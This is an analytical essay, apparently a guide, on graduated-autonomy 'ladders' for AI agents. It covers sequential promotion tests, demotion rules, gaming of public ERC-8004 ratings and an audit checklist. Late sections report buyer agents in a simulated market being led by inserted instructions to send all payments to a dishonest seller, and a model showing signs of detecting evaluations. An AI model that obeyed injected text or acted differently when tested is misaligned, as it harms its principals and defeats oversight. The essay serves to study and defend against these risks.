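Suppose the shop promotes any agent that completes 50 actions in a row without an error. An agent that errs 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of doing this on a given attempt, since 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. If it can start again after each error, it will succeed eventually. For an error rate q and a required run of n actions, the average number of actions until the first such run is:

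((1 − q)^(−n) − 1) / q

If promotion requires 50 consecutive refunds without an error, an agent with a 5% error rate will need about 240 refunds on average to qualify. At 30 refunds a day, it would get there in about eight days, and its error rate would still be 5%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the same mistake in companies that watch a reliability dashboard and release an agent when the number looks good enough. An ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so it is invalid if someone keeps checking the results and stops when they look good.

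The table compares several remedies for this poor agent and for a better one that errs 1% of the time.

| Rule | Agent with 5% errors | Agent with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clean, one attempt | 7.7% chance of promotion | 61% chance |
| 50 clean, three attempts | 21% chance | 94% chance |
| 50 clean, unlimited attempts | Certain, after 240 actions on average | Certain, after 65 |
| 100 clean, unlimited attempts | Certain, after 3,360 | Certain, after 173 |
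| Sequential test | At most a 5% chance, ever | Certain, after about 122 |

*Limited attempts* are simple, but a strict limit turns away many good agents. The limit also has to apply to the operator, because if a provider could enter ten copies of the poor agent under different names, there would be a 55% chance that at least one passed on its first attempt. *Longer runs* delay the poor agent much more than the good one, but the poor agent can still pass eventually.

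A *sequential test* keeps a running total of the evidence, which the shop can check after every action. The version in the table starts at 1 and compares a 5% error rate with a 1% error rate. Each clean action multiplies the total by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, because a clean action is slightly more likely from an agent with the 1% error rate. Each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The shop promotes the agent when the total reaches 20, which takes 73 clean actions with no errors. Each error raises the number of clean actions needed by about 39.

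If the agent's true error rate is 5% or higher, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs. This guarantee doesn't cover agents that are only slightly better. An agent with a 3% error rate has roughly an even chance of eventually passing, so the shop should base the test on the error rate it cannot accept.

For $200 refunds that rate is 2%. If the shop hopes for an agent with a 0.5% error rate, the agent needs 198 clean refunds to pass the test, plus about 91 more for each error. An agent that good would pass after about 367 refunds on average, which costs the shop nearly $1,500 in checks. If the rule were 150 clean refunds in a row with unlimited attempts, the same agent would pass after about 224 refunds on average. But an agent with a 2% error rate would also pass, after an average of about 985.

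Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more general form of this test, and in their trials it wrongly certified at most 4.7% of systems, within the 5% limit. The test allows actions to depend on each other, but it assumes that an unacceptable agent's chance of getting the next action right, given its record so far, never exceeds the acceptable rate. A long run of easy refunds would break that assumption. The test can also be slow if the shop guesses badly how good the agent is. Certifying the same kind of system took an average of about 15 to 404 tasks, depending on the setting.

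### Making attempts expensive

Unlimited attempts are less of a problem if each one costs the operator more than the expected gain. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is a placebo. If the regulator approves any drug that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, and approval is worth $1 billion, the company still expects to make $40 million after paying for the trial.

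Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to remove that incentive when rewards come in stages. An unacceptable agent has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching evidence level a, measured in the same way as the running total above. If reaching level a₁ earns it r₁ and reaching a₂ earns it a further r₂, it cannot expect to profit when:

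r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ ≤ cost of entry

Suppose an incompetent provider would collect $400 in extra fees on the middle rung before the shop demoted it, and another $2,000 on the top rung. If the middle rung requires an evidence level of 20 and the top rung 200, the entry cost must be at least $400/20 + $2,000/200 = $30. The provider has to lose this $30 on every attempt, so a refundable deposit doesn't count.

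The result lets the shop trade money against evidence only when guarding against incompetence. A dishonest provider's agent may work perfectly until it steals. This test doesn't class such an agent as unacceptable, so only the stake and the exposure limit protect the shop from it.

### Human sign-off

In many designs, the system can propose a promotion, but a person decides. The Cloud Security Alliance's top level needs approval from a technical owner, the security team, a business owner and a risk committee. The blogger shyanming, in *Earned, Not Configured*, adds that policy should set a ceiling for each kind of action, and that the agent's level should depend on its record only below that ceiling. Otherwise, after a good month, someone could delegate work whose consequences are too severe for any record to justify.

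A person can notice that all the clean refunds came from one faulty batch of lamps, which a count wouldn't show. But requiring that person's sign-off adds little if they see only the score.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires a sign-off and a rate of human corrections that is both low and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier. Read literally, this would block promotion for an agent that has never needed a correction, because its rate cannot fall below zero.

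### Slow promotion and fast demotion

The usual advice is to promote slowly and demote fast. A late promotion uses some of the shop's staff time, while a late demotion can cost the shop a full day's cap for every day of delay. Suppose an alarm goes off on the top rung, where the agent can refund up to $2,000 a day. Suspending the agent for a day costs $140 in total, because the shop's staff must handle 30 refunds at $4 each and the provider loses $20. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 7% chance that the agent would otherwise lose the whole $2,000.

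Events other than a loss can trigger a demotion. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, would automatically demote an agent if repeated tests show that a model upgrade has made it worse. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, demotes an agent only in the category of work where its failure rate has exceeded a limit.

Fast demotion can fail when performance declines gradually. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule with six levels of authority. An agent rose one level after three consecutive readings clearly above its current band, and fell immediately if its score dropped by more than 0.10 in one step. They compared this rule with a symmetric one that required three readings to move an agent in either direction, using 100 simulated histories in which conditions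 worsened for 20 steps.

When the decline was sudden, the fast rule left the agent with too much authority for an average of 0.8 of the 20 steps, compared with 9.8 for the symmetric rule. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps, the fast rule's average rose to between 15.9 and 18.9, while the symmetric rule's stayed at about 10. In most of these histories, no single drop was large enough to trigger the fast rule, so the agent kept its level however far its score fell.

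Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, but they have not tested it. AWS's rule has such a trigger, which demotes an agent when its score reaches the bottom of its tier. The simulation used invented data and no real agent, but the flaw follows from the rule itself and would affect any ladder that reacts only to sudden drops.

Rules with memory can also give different authority to agents in the same condition. Under AWS's thresholds, an agent that scores 73 may be in T2 if it is on the way up or in T3 if it is on the way down. In Shihab and colleagues' simulation, two agents with identical readings could be three levels apart. The shop itself should therefore store the promotion history, because an agent that supplied its own history could claim the higher level.

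### False alarms and hostile complaints

Suppose the shop's monitoring raises one false alarm per 1,000 refunds. An agent that handles 30 a day will trigger one about every 33 days. If each alarm sends it to the bottom and the climb back takes 60 days, a good agent will spend about 36% of its time on the top rung, and each false alarm will cost the provider $1,200 in lost income. If the shop instead suspends the agent for two days while somebody investigates, the agent will spend 94% of its time at the top and the provider will lose $40 per alarm. The shop can therefore demote agents quickly, as long as the demotion is provisional at first.

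Rivals can exploit a rule that reacts to complaints automatically. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. That is reasonable among colleagues, who can ask one another what happened. In an open market, a competing provider could buy a cheap item from the shop, receive a correct answer from the agent and complain anyway.

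AWS's design has a similar weakness. It demotes an agent when it detects a prompt injection, and it detects these partly by looking for known phrases. If the agent copies a customer's message into a support ticket, a rival could put such a phrase in the message and get the agent demoted even if the agent ignored the instruction. A fairer rule would block the action but demote the agent only if it obeyed.

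For refunds, the shop can require each complaint to cite a real order, then spend $4 checking it. Only confirmed errors should count against the agent. If many complaints arrive at once, the shop can lower the daily cap while it checks them, which limits its possible losses before it knows which complaints are valid.

### Appeals and the way back up

None of these designs includes a full appeals process. The refund shop could promise a decision on each appeal within two days, made by someone who neither reported the problem nor gains from the penalty.

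| Finding | Agent's rung | Record |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Restored immediately | No penalty |
| Honest error | One rung lower until it passes a new test | Error stays in the configuration's record |
| Dishonesty by the provider | Bottom rung or removal | Permanent entry in the operator's record, and a claim on the stake |

After an honest error, the provider should first explain the cause and show that it has been fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance requires this before promotion to its two highest levels. Weber and Taneja require a demoted agent to meet the normal promotion criteria again and get a new human sign-off.

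Each new test also gives a poor agent another chance to pass by luck. At 5% per test, its chance of passing at least one of ten tests could reach 40%. The shop can limit this by doubling the required evidence at each new test, from 20 to 40 to 80. The agent's chances are then at most 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, so its total chance stays below 10% however many times it returns. For $200 refunds, the second climb takes 243 clean refunds instead of 198, so an honest provider can still recover.

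An agent can be demoted despite earlier success. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, a certificate stays valid once issued, which they confirmed by running a certified system through 340 consecutive failures. That is correct for a certificate that describes past evidence, but the shop needs a separate test of whether the agent still deserves its rung.

### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose a new complaints agent with a $20 limit asks the shop's trusted payments agent, which has a $2,000 limit, to refund $500. If the payment service checks only the payments agent's limit, the complaints agent has in effect promoted itself. Under AWS's rule, the lowest tier in a delegation chain governs the action, so the request would fail. To apply this rule, the payment service has to identify every agent in the chain.

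A chain of agents should have no more authority than its lowest-rung agent, and sometimes it should have less. If five agents each independently err 1% of the time, and all five must be right, the chain errs 4.9% of the time. It would fail the shop's 2% standard for $200 refunds even though every agent would pass. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread down a long chain when each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule.

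Adding a second agent as a checker helps less than one might expect. In an experiment with 6,000 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues passed work between two agents that used the same model. On 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did. When the second agent used a different model, both failed on 74% to 79% of such tasks. So the shop should not raise a chain's rung just because a second copy of the same model approved the result.

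### How people promote agents in practice

Most people have no formal ladder for their agents, but they make similar decisions when they choose how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied these choices in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

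Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Its internal data fit the idea that people trust an agent more after seeing it perform well. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Other explanations are possible. The product required approval by default, so some users may have taken time to change a setting they never wanted. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left before their 750th session. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no visible break when new models came out. If users had started again cautiously with each model, as a strict ladder would require, there would probably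 have been some dips.

Later data point more clearly to users approving requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

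The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its product. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests make people careless, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In August, Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on most plans, so new users on those plans now start with an agent whose autonomy is based on the company's tests instead of their own experience.

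These figures are a problem for any ladder that treats approval as evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance promotes an agent to its third level after four weeks if people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), a design for software releases, requires 90% agreement over 50 actions. Users who approve 97% of requests out of habit would pass almost any agent under either rule. If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, 150 approvals would be equivalent to about 20 proper checks, which would support only an upper limit of about 15% on the error rate.

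*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore counts human approval only if the log shows that the review was substantive. Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests. Some of that gap must come from plans being easier to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that a reviewer will examine one proposed promotion, with the evidence attached, more carefully than a refund request that comes after hundreds of others.

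## How ladders are gamed and how it shows

A promotion rule works only if the record it relies on is accurate. The ratings published under ERC-8004 are the largest public collection of agent records, and anyone can add one for less than a cent on two of the three main networks.

### What the public ratings contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January to 13 May 2026.

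| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
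| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Judging by the second row, roughly 12,000 of the 173,473 agents might be working. This estimate is generous, because a file can declare a service that never responds. Nearly half of the agents with a usable description (49,187) share the same stock text, which describes a trading agent "with on-chain reputation".

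*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026), which looked only at Ethereum, also found many registrations but little activity. Another Ethereum study, discussed in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, suggests that high fees there hide real activity, since agents may deal with one another on cheaper networks or off the blockchain. That may be true of Ethereum, but it explains less about Base, where fees are tiny and most registered agents still offer no service.

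The lack of evidence behind the ratings is harder to explain away. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made a payment of the kind x402 uses, and they wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some of these reviewers may be honest, since a monitoring service can check for free whether an agent responds, but their ratings can't show that a paying customer was satisfied.

The ratings also use different units. On Base, 764 of them exceed 100, and 730 of those record an agent's revenue. Reviews on Ethereum mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one, so 4 out of 5 and 86 out of 100 average to 45. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains had almost no correlation.

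### How the study flagged reviewers, and how it could be wrong

A new blockchain wallet needs a little currency to pay its first fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that sender, and so on back to a root. They flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a root, and counted an address that appeared on several networks as one party.

This can flag innocent people, because an exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and a company may fund wallets for its users. The study excludes smart contracts as funders, but it doesn't mention excluding exchanges and gives no false-positive rate.

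The study's own data give a reason to doubt many of its flags. On Base, 669 ratings cite an x402 payment by its unique number, and 668 of those numbers lead to real payments into one marketplace's escrow. The study flags all but 57 of the 770 Base ratings that offer any payment proof, so it must have flagged at least 611 of the 668. Either the buyers and sellers in that marketplace were largely the same people, or the marketplace supplied its customers' wallets and the flags are wrong. The study takes the high share of flagged ratings as a sign that payment proofs mean little, but it can't rule out that the marketplace supplied the wallets.

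The main method can also miss coordination because it ignores funding through smart contracts. In a separate step, the researchers found 80 wallets on Base that one operator had funded this way. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets were never used again.

So the flagged shares are rough estimates. But almost no rating comes with evidence that a dealing took place. That finding doesn't depend on the flagged shares, and it is enough reason to keep these scores out of a promotion rule.

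### The price of a better score

Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m, and somebody wants to raise the average to τ with ratings of the highest value, v_max. The number of extra ratings needed, rounded up, is:

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)

An agent whose ten ratings average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base. An agent with 1,000 ratings and the same average would need 1,000 more, for $2.70. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more, so the median costs in the table equal the fee for a single rating. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of changing its score.

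The formula is based on a maximum rating of 100, but the registry's contract accepts far larger numbers, so a single rating of 190 would also lift the first agent to 90. One rating of about −155,000 would bring the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero.

A scoring system can make records with few ratings harder to exploit by pulling their scores towards a neutral value. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes a shared rating platform that does this and also lets old ratings fade. Suppose a platform adds ten imaginary ratings of 50 to every record. A newcomer would then need 40 ratings of 100, instead of one, to reach a score of 90. Those 40 ratings would still cost only 11 cents at Base's prices, so the adjustment helps with accidents and small samples but hardly affects a deliberate attack.

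### What the study recommends

Xiong and colleagues propose several changes to the standard:

- The standard should define one test of whether an agent is live, and discovery tools should hide agents that fail it.
- Each kind of rating should have a fixed unit and range, which the contract enforces.
- Summaries should use a median or trimmed mean and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
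- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that the contract can verify.
- The cost of influencing a score should grow with the value that depends on it, for example through a stake.
- The standard should include a default filter for fake reviewers, with caps on the influence of wallets that share a funder.

The fixed range is the easiest improvement, because it rules out ratings like −155,000. A median protects less than it seems to. If the ten honest ratings are all 80, adding ten ratings of 100 raises both the median and the mean to 90.

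Tying ratings to payments is more promising but harder. The contract would have to confirm that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. The researchers tried to match payments to agents and often couldn't, because several agents may share a wallet and a marketplace may collect all its payments in one escrow. A provider could also pass this check by buying from itself. Caps on linked wallets would reduce this problem, but would also cut the influence of honest customers who use the same exchange.

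The study advises against carrying scores from one blockchain to another until each network's ratings are sound, because fake reputations from the weakest network would otherwise spread to the rest. That is a good reason to delay proposals such as TAP.

The researchers reported their findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and revised the paper after hearing back. They accept that the open format is deliberate. Ethereum warns in the standard's text that fake identities can inflate scores, and it expects other parties to build systems that rate the reviewers. Those systems had not yet emerged at the time of the study.

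### Mutual praise

The study measured two of the patterns that groups leave when they praise their own agents. One is the number of different agents a group rates, divided by its total number of ratings. The other is the share of ratings in which a reviewer rates the same agent again.

On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents. Only 27 reviewer-agent pairings were possible, so 70% of the ratings were repeats, and 89% of them were scores of 100. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that network. The 80 short-lived wallets on Base show the opposite pattern, in which many reviewers each left a few identical ratings.

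A participant in Ethereum's public discussion of the standard suggested marking a score as low-confidence unless the agent has more than ten different reviewers and the number of reviewers is more than 0.3 times the number of ratings. The rule would flag the BNB group, whose 312 agents received an average of 70 ratings each from at most 20 reviewers, a ratio of no more than 0.29. It would miss a group like the one on Base, because 80 wallets that each rate an agent once produce a ratio of 1.

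Counting reviewers is a weak defence wherever wallets are free. Local trust is a better one because it ignores reviewers whom no real customer has dealt with. A shop that has to use public ratings can at least group reviewers by funder, count each group once, and check whether the agent still qualifies.

### False complaints

A rival can use the same cheap identities to lower a score. But a low rating from a suspicious wallet isn't necessarily an attack. The study compared scores with and without the flagged ratings, for agents that also had other ratings. The flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The largest flagged group on BNB mostly gave scores of 70, which looks more like automated filler than sabotage.

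Hostile complaints tend to arrive together, come from accounts with no other purchases, and mention no specific order. They may also arrive just as a competitor offers its services. These signs don't prove bad faith. A real fault can also produce thirty complaints in an hour, so the shop still has to check the orders.

One version of Ethereum's standard tries to prevent false complaints by requiring customers to have the operator's signed permission to rate an agent. The deployed contracts instead let anyone except the agent's owner or operator leave a rating. Requiring permission would stop strangers from attacking an agent with false complaints, but an operator could also refuse permission to customers who seem likely to complain. Requiring a payment record is better, because the operator can't withhold it after taking the money. The flow-based design of *AgentValve* goes further by making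 a hostile buyer pay honest sellers before its complaints can damage anyone.

*ERC-8259*, a draft proposal for a registry of agents' reputations and threats, lists false reports among the main attacks. The remedies under discussion include approval by several signers, stakes that false reporters could lose, and a limit on how much a reputation can change in one period. That limit would protect a thief as well as an honest agent, so the shop could apply it to unverified complaints and still demote an agent at once for a theft it has confirmed.

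### Easy tasks before a valuable one

An operator can get an agent to the top rung without fake customers if the real work on the lower rungs is mostly easy. Suppose 99% of the complaints on those rungs are simple and 1% involve disputed facts. The agent mishandles 0.1% of the simple complaints and 10% of the disputed ones. Its overall error rate is just under 0.2%, which meets the shop's top-rung standard of at most 1 error in 500.

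If half of the $2,000 complaints involve a dispute, the agent will get about 5% of the total wrong. That costs the shop an average of $101 per refund, while a staff member could handle each one for $4. The shop loses this money even though nobody has lied and every entry in the record is correct.

One sign of gaming is that the mix of work in an agent's record differs from the mix on the next rung. Another is a burst of small, similar jobs shortly before a promotion, especially if they come from new customers. The shop can correct for the mix by calculating a separate error rate for each kind of complaint and weighting each rate by how common that kind is on the higher rung. In this example, the correction raises the estimated error rate from 0.2% to 5%.

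The correction also shows how little evidence the shop has. Even an agent that never errs on simple complaints would need an error rate below 0.4% on disputed ones, and establishing that takes about 750 checks with no errors. If one complaint in a hundred is disputed, the agent would have to handle 75,000 complaints to produce 750 disputed ones. The shop should therefore plant disputed cases or keep a person involved in disputed refunds at every rung.

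### Long good conduct, then betrayal

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch in October 2021 and by 2023 was publishing its releases. In between, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list about slow progress and pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control.

In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing a backdoor that could have let an outsider run commands on servers that used them. Collin wrote on the project's website that Jia Tan created and signed both release files. Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor while investigating slow remote logins. In his test, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He reported the backdoor to the oss-security mailing list on 29 March.

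About 28 months passed between the first patch and the first bad release, so no practical waiting period would have prevented the release. Sharif's ladder, for example, reaches its top level in 51 days. A longer record wouldn't have helped either, because the useful patches were real.

Two signs appeared before the harm. The accounts that pressed for a change of control had little other history in the project. According to Freund, part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code that people assumed they were built from. This difference didn't stand out because release files often contain extra generated material.

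The remedy for this kind of betrayal is to check each dangerous action, however good the record. If a second person had been required to rebuild each release from the public code and compare the results, one trusted contributor could not have slipped in the extra part unnoticed. A participant in Ethereum's discussion argued that a reputation is a claim about past conduct and doesn't prove that the next action is sound. Likewise, the refund shop can have a person approve every $2,000 refund, even from an agent with years of clean work. Stakes also help when the operator wants money, but whoever was behind Jia Tan may not have wanted it.

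### Many agents with one model

Suppose a marketplace has 40 refund agents on its top rung, each from a different provider and each with an exposure of $6,000. In any month, each agent has a 1% chance of failing badly enough to lose the full amount. The expected loss is $2,400 a month.

If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more agents fail in the same month is about 1 in 20,000. If all 40 use the same model and fail together, the expected loss is still $2,400, but there is a 1% chance every month of losing $240,000. Nobody can see this risk by looking at the separate caps and 40 clean records. A trick that gets one of these agents to accept a forged picture will probably work on the rest, and whoever discovers it can use it on all of them the same day.

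Bhardwaj and colleagues found that agents sharing a model tend to fail on the same tasks. This shared weakness shows when agents from supposedly unrelated providers make the same mistakes on the same cases. A marketplace can check for it early by giving every agent the same set of planted cases.

It should also cap the combined exposure of all agents that share a model. If it can afford to lose $60,000, it should allow ten of these agents on the top rung, not 40. To do this, it needs to know which model each provider uses, and attestation or outside testing is more reliable for that than the provider's profile. It should similarly discount the agents' records, because 40 clean records from one model provide less evidence about a new kind of fraud than 40 from different models.

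### When the reader is also a language model

A relying party may use its own AI agent to choose among providers, and that agent can be misled by what it reads. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where some AI agents bought for customers and others sold. Some sellers invented awards and certificates, posted fake reviews or warned buyers about rivals. Others inserted text meant to override the buyer's instructions.

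The results depended heavily on the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. Fake credentials and reviews won extra payments from two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Inserted instructions led these two models and GPT-4o to send all of their payments to the dishonest seller. The buying agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

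These models are all more than a year old, so the exact results are weak evidence about current ones. The differences between them still matter to anyone designing a ladder, because the same false review was harmless to one buyer and decisive for another. It is a sign of trouble if the agent's choice changes when someone removes the sellers' own descriptions or shuffles the offers.

The safest remedy is to keep the language model out of decisions about authority. It can read reviews to suggest which providers to try, while an ordinary program sets each provider's rung from checked refunds, verified payments and the deposit. The program should get each certificate's status directly from the issuer, since a seller can type the name of any award into its profile.

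A model that detects tests may behave better on low rungs, where tests are constant, than on high ones. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

### A checklist for auditing a ladder

1. Recalculate the exposure on each rung from the time it really took to detect past errors. Add together all agents that share an operator or a model.
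2. Pick 20 entries from an agent's record at random and trace each one to a real job, a payment and an independent customer.
3. Remove the largest group of linked reviewers and see which agents would lose their rung.
4. Compare the kinds of work in the record with the work on the next rung, and recalculate the error rate for the new mix.
5. Give the reviewers some known errors and measure how many they catch.
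6. Confirm that the model, prompt and tools now in use are the ones that earned the record.
7. Check that the stake is at least the possible gain from theft divided by the chance of proving it, and that the operator can't withdraw it before a slow fraud comes to light.
8. Use a test agent to request an action above its limit, both directly and through an agent on a higher rung.
9. File a false complaint against a test agent and time how long it takes to get its rung back.
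10. List every action on the top rung that one agent can complete alone, and decide which of them need an independent check however good the agent's record is.
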